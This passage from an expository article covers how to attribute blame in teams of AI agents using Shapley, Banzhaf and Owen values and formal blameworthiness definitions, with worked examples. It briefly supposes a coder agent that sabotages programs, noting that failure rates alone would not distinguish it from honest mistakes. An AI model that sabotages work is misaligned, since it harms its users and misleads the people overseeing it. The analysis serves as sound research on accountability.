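Here f is the formula, zᵢ is one of user i's numbers, z stands for everyone's numbers, and τ runs from 0 to 1 as these numbers increase. A user's share is the sum of their three results. This share is called the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to quantities that change gradually. The two values can differ. If the measure is x²y, where x and y belong to two users and both equal 1, the Aumann–Shapley values are 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley value gives each user 1/2 because the measure is zero if either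 user is missing.

The method is fast because it has a smooth formula for the outcome. No such formula predicts whether C's program will pass its tests, so the method can't replace the software team's replays. It also doesn't estimate how the other users would have acted if one of them had stayed silent, and the paper says that its shares are not claims about causes.

The study shows that calculating shares on a smaller population to save work can distort them. For one topic and formula, the top 10% of accounts by followers received 24% of the total among all users. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible accounts, accounts from that same group received 48%. Random samples of 100 understated the share of the top 1%, at 0.8% instead of 3.7%. Developers of a large simulation therefore can't assume that shares calculated for a hundred agents will hold for the whole population.

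## Is a Shapley share a measure of blame?

A Shapley value, however precisely measured, is an average change in the failure rate. An agent can raise the failure rate without deserving blame, perhaps because it lacked the information it needed or had no better option. Weinberg argues that causal attribution is necessary for moral or legal responsibility but not sufficient, since intent, context and human oversight matter too. Papers on agent teams nevertheless often present Shapley values as a fair measure of responsibility. Ma and colleagues do so for the values they calculate from logs, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* does so for rewards.

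Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at a junction while both are driving below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the collision. The other broke no rule but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the second driver. Triantafyllou and colleagues still use such a method, because it gives clear guidance when one can estimate what would have happened otherwise, but they see it as a complement to judging agents by rules and duties.

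### What the agent knew and what it could do

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame for a single agent. They compare the action a that it took with each alternative a′:

blame relative to a′ = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought the bad outcome was with a than with a′, or zero if a′ was no better. The costs of the two actions are c(a) and c(a′), and N is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's blame is the highest value over all the alternatives.

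Suppose the reviewer R could have run the program on an extra test file and expected the test to lower the chance of failure by 0.20. If the test would have cost 25 units more than approving the program, and N is 100, R's blame is 0.20 × (100 − 25)/100 = 0.15. If R had no reason to think the test would help, its blame is zero, even if a reviewer who runs the test prevents many failures in replays. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include cost because we don't usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person.

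Judging an agent by its own beliefs can be too lenient. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a drunk driver who sincerely believes it is safe to drive. We blame the driver anyway, so the formula can also use the beliefs the agent ought to have had. If the user's request mentioned two currencies and R had read it, R ought to have expected the extra test to help.

What an agent could have done also depends on its abilities. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two self-driving cars meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If it had braked, the first car would have stopped with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.4. So the chance of a crash is 0.2 if only the first car brakes, 0.6 if only the second does, and 0.12 if both do. The first car's Shapley value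 is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to stop.

This difference disappears when both cars are compared with the same reference. If that reference is a car that brakes and stops with probability 0.8, each gets a share of 0.48. Developers do something closer to this when they compare a small language model with a strong reference. The small model's share then includes failures it could not have prevented. That is a good reason to replace the model, but any blame for those failures belongs to whoever gave it the job. Mu and Najib say they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility.

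Failure rates don't reveal intent either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. A coder that sabotages programs and a coder that makes honest mistakes could produce the same failure rate in every coalition, and so get the same Shapley share.

### Blaming a group first

The formula for a single agent can give each agent too little blame when many agents cause harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own choice will make no difference and overfishes too. The fish die, but the formula gives each fisherman close to zero blame.

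Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assign blame to groups first. They measure how much a group's members could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, then reduce the result according to the cost, as in the formula above. The fishermen are very blameworthy as a group if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them spoke the same language. Likewise, if the software gives the coder C no way to ask the planner P a question, the two agents deserve little blame for failing to coordinate.

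Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the whole group's blame among its members, requiring the division to satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the contribution monotonicity described earlier. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

Young's argument uses the dividends, the separate pieces for each group of agents. Removing one group's dividend doesn't change what an agent outside that group adds to any coalition, so that agent's share must stay the same. One can therefore work out its share from a case with fewer dividends. The remaining agents, which belong to every group with a nonzero dividend, are interchangeable, so they must split the remainder equally.

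To illustrate the method, Friedenberg and Halpern use a committee of seven that needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. The first member thought that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that each member who joined in applying social pressure would raise everyone's chance by five percentage points, at a cost of 100, and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000. The other rows show how the results change with a member's beliefs or vote:

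| Difference from the first member | Group's blame | Member's own blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds three points instead of five | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150 instead of 100 | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| Colleagues have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Even the member who voted yes gets some blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. When pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls but the member's rises slightly, since her own vote matters more. Each row is a separate calculation with its own beliefs and costs, so the numbers in the last column don't sum to any group's blame.

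Replays measure how often the team fails with particular reference agents, but not what the original agents expected or what a better action would have cost them, which this method also requires. Developers could take an agent's prompt and the messages it received as evidence of what it could have known, and use tokens or time as the cost. They would still have to decide how much weight to give this cost. Friedenberg and Halpern leave such choices to the user, and say their definition captures at best one of the ways people use the word "blame".

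### Can an agent's blame rise when it improves?

Triantafyllou and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, define blame by how much better a team could have done. If D is a group of agents, its inefficiency is

Δ(D) = best return if only D changes − actual return

The return is the team's expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agents in D may adopt whichever joint policy works best while the other agents behave as before. For the whole team, Δ is the total avoidable loss, and the Shapley value divides it among the agents.

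They show that this division can punish an agent for improving. Two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2, once, and receive a joint reward:

| | Agent 2 takes 0 | Agent 2 takes 1 | Agent 2 takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 takes 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 takes 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

At first both agents take action 0 and earn nothing. Either could have raised the reward to 2 by switching to action 2, so they share the avoidable loss of 2 equally, and each gets a blame of 1. If agent 1 takes action 1 instead, the reward rises to 0.9 and the avoidable loss falls to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve the result, so agent 1 gets the entire 1.1, which is more blame than before although the team is doing better.

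One could defend this result, since agent 1's new action prevents agent 2 from rescuing the team. But if developers used blame as a penalty in training, agent 1 would learn to go back to the worse action. Any rule that divides the whole loss, treats interchangeable agents equally and assigns no blame to agents that make no difference has the same problem, because in the example those three conditions alone determine the values 1 and 1.1.

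The same thing can happen in replays with fixed reference agents. Suppose agents A and B together fail at a rate of 0.9, while every other coalition fails at a rate of 0.1. Each agent's share is 0.4. The developers then rewrite A's prompt to suit B, and the team's failure rate falls to 0.8. But the new A fails at a rate of 0.5 with the reference B, which isn't set up for its messages. A's share rises to 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.55, although the rewrite helped the team.

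Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested this in a simulation. One agent steered through a grid with dangerous cells, and a second could override its moves for a small penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first, and the researchers varied how accurate that model was. A method that rewards good performance should assign the second agent the least blame when its model is correct, but the Shapley value did not.

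### What the alternatives give up

The Shapley value can also assign an agent more of the loss than that agent could have prevented by changing alone. In the earlier example where P's plan and C's program would each ruin every run on its own, Δ is 0 for each agent alone, yet each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Any rule that divides the whole loss between them must do this to at least one of them, because neither could have prevented any of it alone.

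The paper compares the Shapley value with four other methods:

- Marginal contribution charges each agent its own Δ. This is leave-one-out with the best possible replacement. It never punishes an improvement, but the charges can sum to far more than the avoidable loss, or to nothing.
- The Banzhaf index, the plain average over coalitions, treats interchangeable agents equally, but its charges need not sum to the avoidable loss, and it can punish an improvement.
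- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without charging any group more than that group could have gained. It often leaves most of the loss unassigned, and several divisions may fit equally well.
- Average participation is the authors' own method. It splits each group's Δ equally among the members that make a difference in at least one coalition, then averages over all groups.

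The table applies these methods to the example above and to a team of three that always fails but would succeed if any two of its agents improved. The avoidable loss in the team of three is 1.

| Method | Agent 1's blame before improving | Agent 1's blame afterwards | Total blame in the team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
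| Max-efficient rationality | 0 to 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Average participation lowers agent 1's blame after the improvement and never assigns the team more total blame than the avoidable loss. But it leaves part of the loss unassigned, such as 0.43 in the team of three. It also guarantees that an agent's blame won't rise when the agent improves only if the same agents make a difference before and after the improvement. The two-agent example doesn't meet that condition, although agent 1's blame still falls.

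Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. Developers who want to account for the whole failure rate can use the Shapley value. Those who want to reward agents for improving are safer with marginal contribution, as long as they don't read its scores as parts of a total.

### Giving agents the benefit of the doubt

Blame is harder to justify when developers have only an estimate of how the agents behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a condition called Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this condition, an agent must never get more blame under uncertainty than it would if every agent's behaviour were known exactly.

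One way to avoid blaming any agent too much is to consider every pattern of behaviour that fits the evidence and assign each agent its lowest Shapley value across them. Limiting the total blame isn't enough. In tests, a method that assumes the pattern of behaviour with the best result for the team never overstated the total, but it sometimes gave an individual agent too much blame.

The software team's developers could do something similar by reporting the lower end of each confidence interval. With 50 runs per coalition, the standard error of a share is about 0.04, so they would subtract about 0.08 from each one:

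| | P | C | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.092 | 0.80 |
| Lower end of the interval | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

R's share falls almost to zero, and 0.24 of the added failure rate goes unassigned. In the simulations, too, this approach assigned less blame as uncertainty grew. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that blaming agents too little can encourage bad behaviour. The rule therefore suits decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as permanently withdrawing an agent. A developer only choosing which prompt to inspect first can use the ordinary estimates.

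Inconsistent scoring of runs may add further doubt. In the medical test by Jiang and colleagues, a language model judged the same answers three times at temperature zero. Its verdicts on the full team's answers differed for 5.34% of the rubric items, and 22.33% of the items had differing verdicts for at least one coalition.

### Counting one agent as two

Suppose a failure happens only when agents A and B are both originals. Each has a share of 1/2. The developers then split B into two agents, B1 and B2, that together do B's work, so the failure now needs all three originals. Each agent's share is now 1/3, so B1 and B2 together get 2/3 of the blame, although the system behaves as it did before.

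Splitting B can also reduce its share of the blame. If B1 and B2 are copies, and A fails together with either of them, A gets 2/3 and the copies get 1/6 each, so B's total falls to 1/3. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies the same weakness in payments for data, where a seller may be able to earn more by offering copies under false identities.

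Under the Banzhaf index, the values of B1 and B2 always sum to what B would get as a single agent, a property called 2-efficiency. Their sum is therefore 1/2 in both cases. But A's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4 when the failure needs all three agents, and rises to 3/4 when B1 and B2 are copies, so the three values no longer sum to 1.

The Owen value corrects the split by dividing blame between groups first and then within each group. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give a formula based on dividends. If a set of agents T has the dividend a(T), each member i receives

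a(T) / (m × k)

where m is the number of groups with at least one member in T, and k is the number of members of T in i's own group. If B1 and B2 form one group and A forms another, A gets 1/(2 × 1) = 1/2, and B1 and B2 each get 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4. A group's total always equals the Shapley value it would have as a single agent.

But someone must choose the groups, and there may be several reasonable choices. Suppose A and B1 run on the same language model, and the developers want to compare models rather than roles:

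| Method | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owen value, B1 and B2 grouped | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Owen value, A and B1 grouped | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

B2's share doubles when the developers group the agents by model. The three agents then get different shares, even though they have identical effects on the failure rate. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dimensions of Power* that the Owen value doesn't satisfy symmetry. They also warn against comparing scores for sets of agents under different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game.

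The choice of groups matters most in large teams. If a lead agent and 999 helpers fail only when all 1,000 are originals, the lead's Shapley value is 1/1,000. If the helpers form one group, the lead's Owen value is 1/2. Developers should therefore choose the groups before they see the results, and base them on something that matters for the decision, such as who maintains each agent.

### Who should carry a pair term?

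The Shapley value splits the joint dividend of P and C equally between them. This follows from the symmetry axiom and does not measure fault. The split is equal even if P ignored a clear request while C followed its instructions exactly, or if C ignored a clear plan.

If the developers drop symmetry, they can divide the joint terms unequally and still meet the other three axioms. For example, they could give each joint term to the last agent in the workflow involved in it, on the grounds that each agent should check what it receives. If agents are instead entitled to trust what they receive, the term should go to the first agent involved.

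| Who carries each joint term | P | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last agent involved | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All agents involved, equally | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.092 |
| The first agent involved | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

All three divisions sum to 0.80 and use the same eight failure rates. They differ only in their assumptions about the agents' duties. The choice of reference agent involves a similar assumption.

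An equal split is reasonable when the developers know nothing about those duties, or need one number per agent to divide a repair budget. It also prevents agents from escaping blame by pointing to one another, as the fishermen could. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, the Shapley value gave reasonable results in the legal cases mentioned earlier, and those results fit some previous court decisions. Unlike the pair terms, the equal shares stay the same if the developers score the failure avoided instead.

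Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper against dividing the term. Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient is responsible for a particular amount of it. He would presumably reject the requirement that individual shares sum to the group's blame. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) similarly says that some interactions cannot be attributed to individuals, and suggests that the Banzhaf index may be more appropriate for them. But the Banzhaf index also gives each member of a pair half of the pair's dividend, so it doesn't solve this problem.

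The developers can instead report the joint terms separately, as in the earlier table of dividends. This describes the failure more accurately, but the list quickly becomes unmanageable in larger teams. Someone also still has to read the messages between P and C before deciding who was at fault.

Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover full damages from any one of the responsible parties, who may then seek contributions from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think this rule reflects considerations other than blame, and expect blame to matter again when the parties divide the damages among themselves. Developers can likewise fix a joint failure by making the easier repair, without first deciding which agent was at fault.
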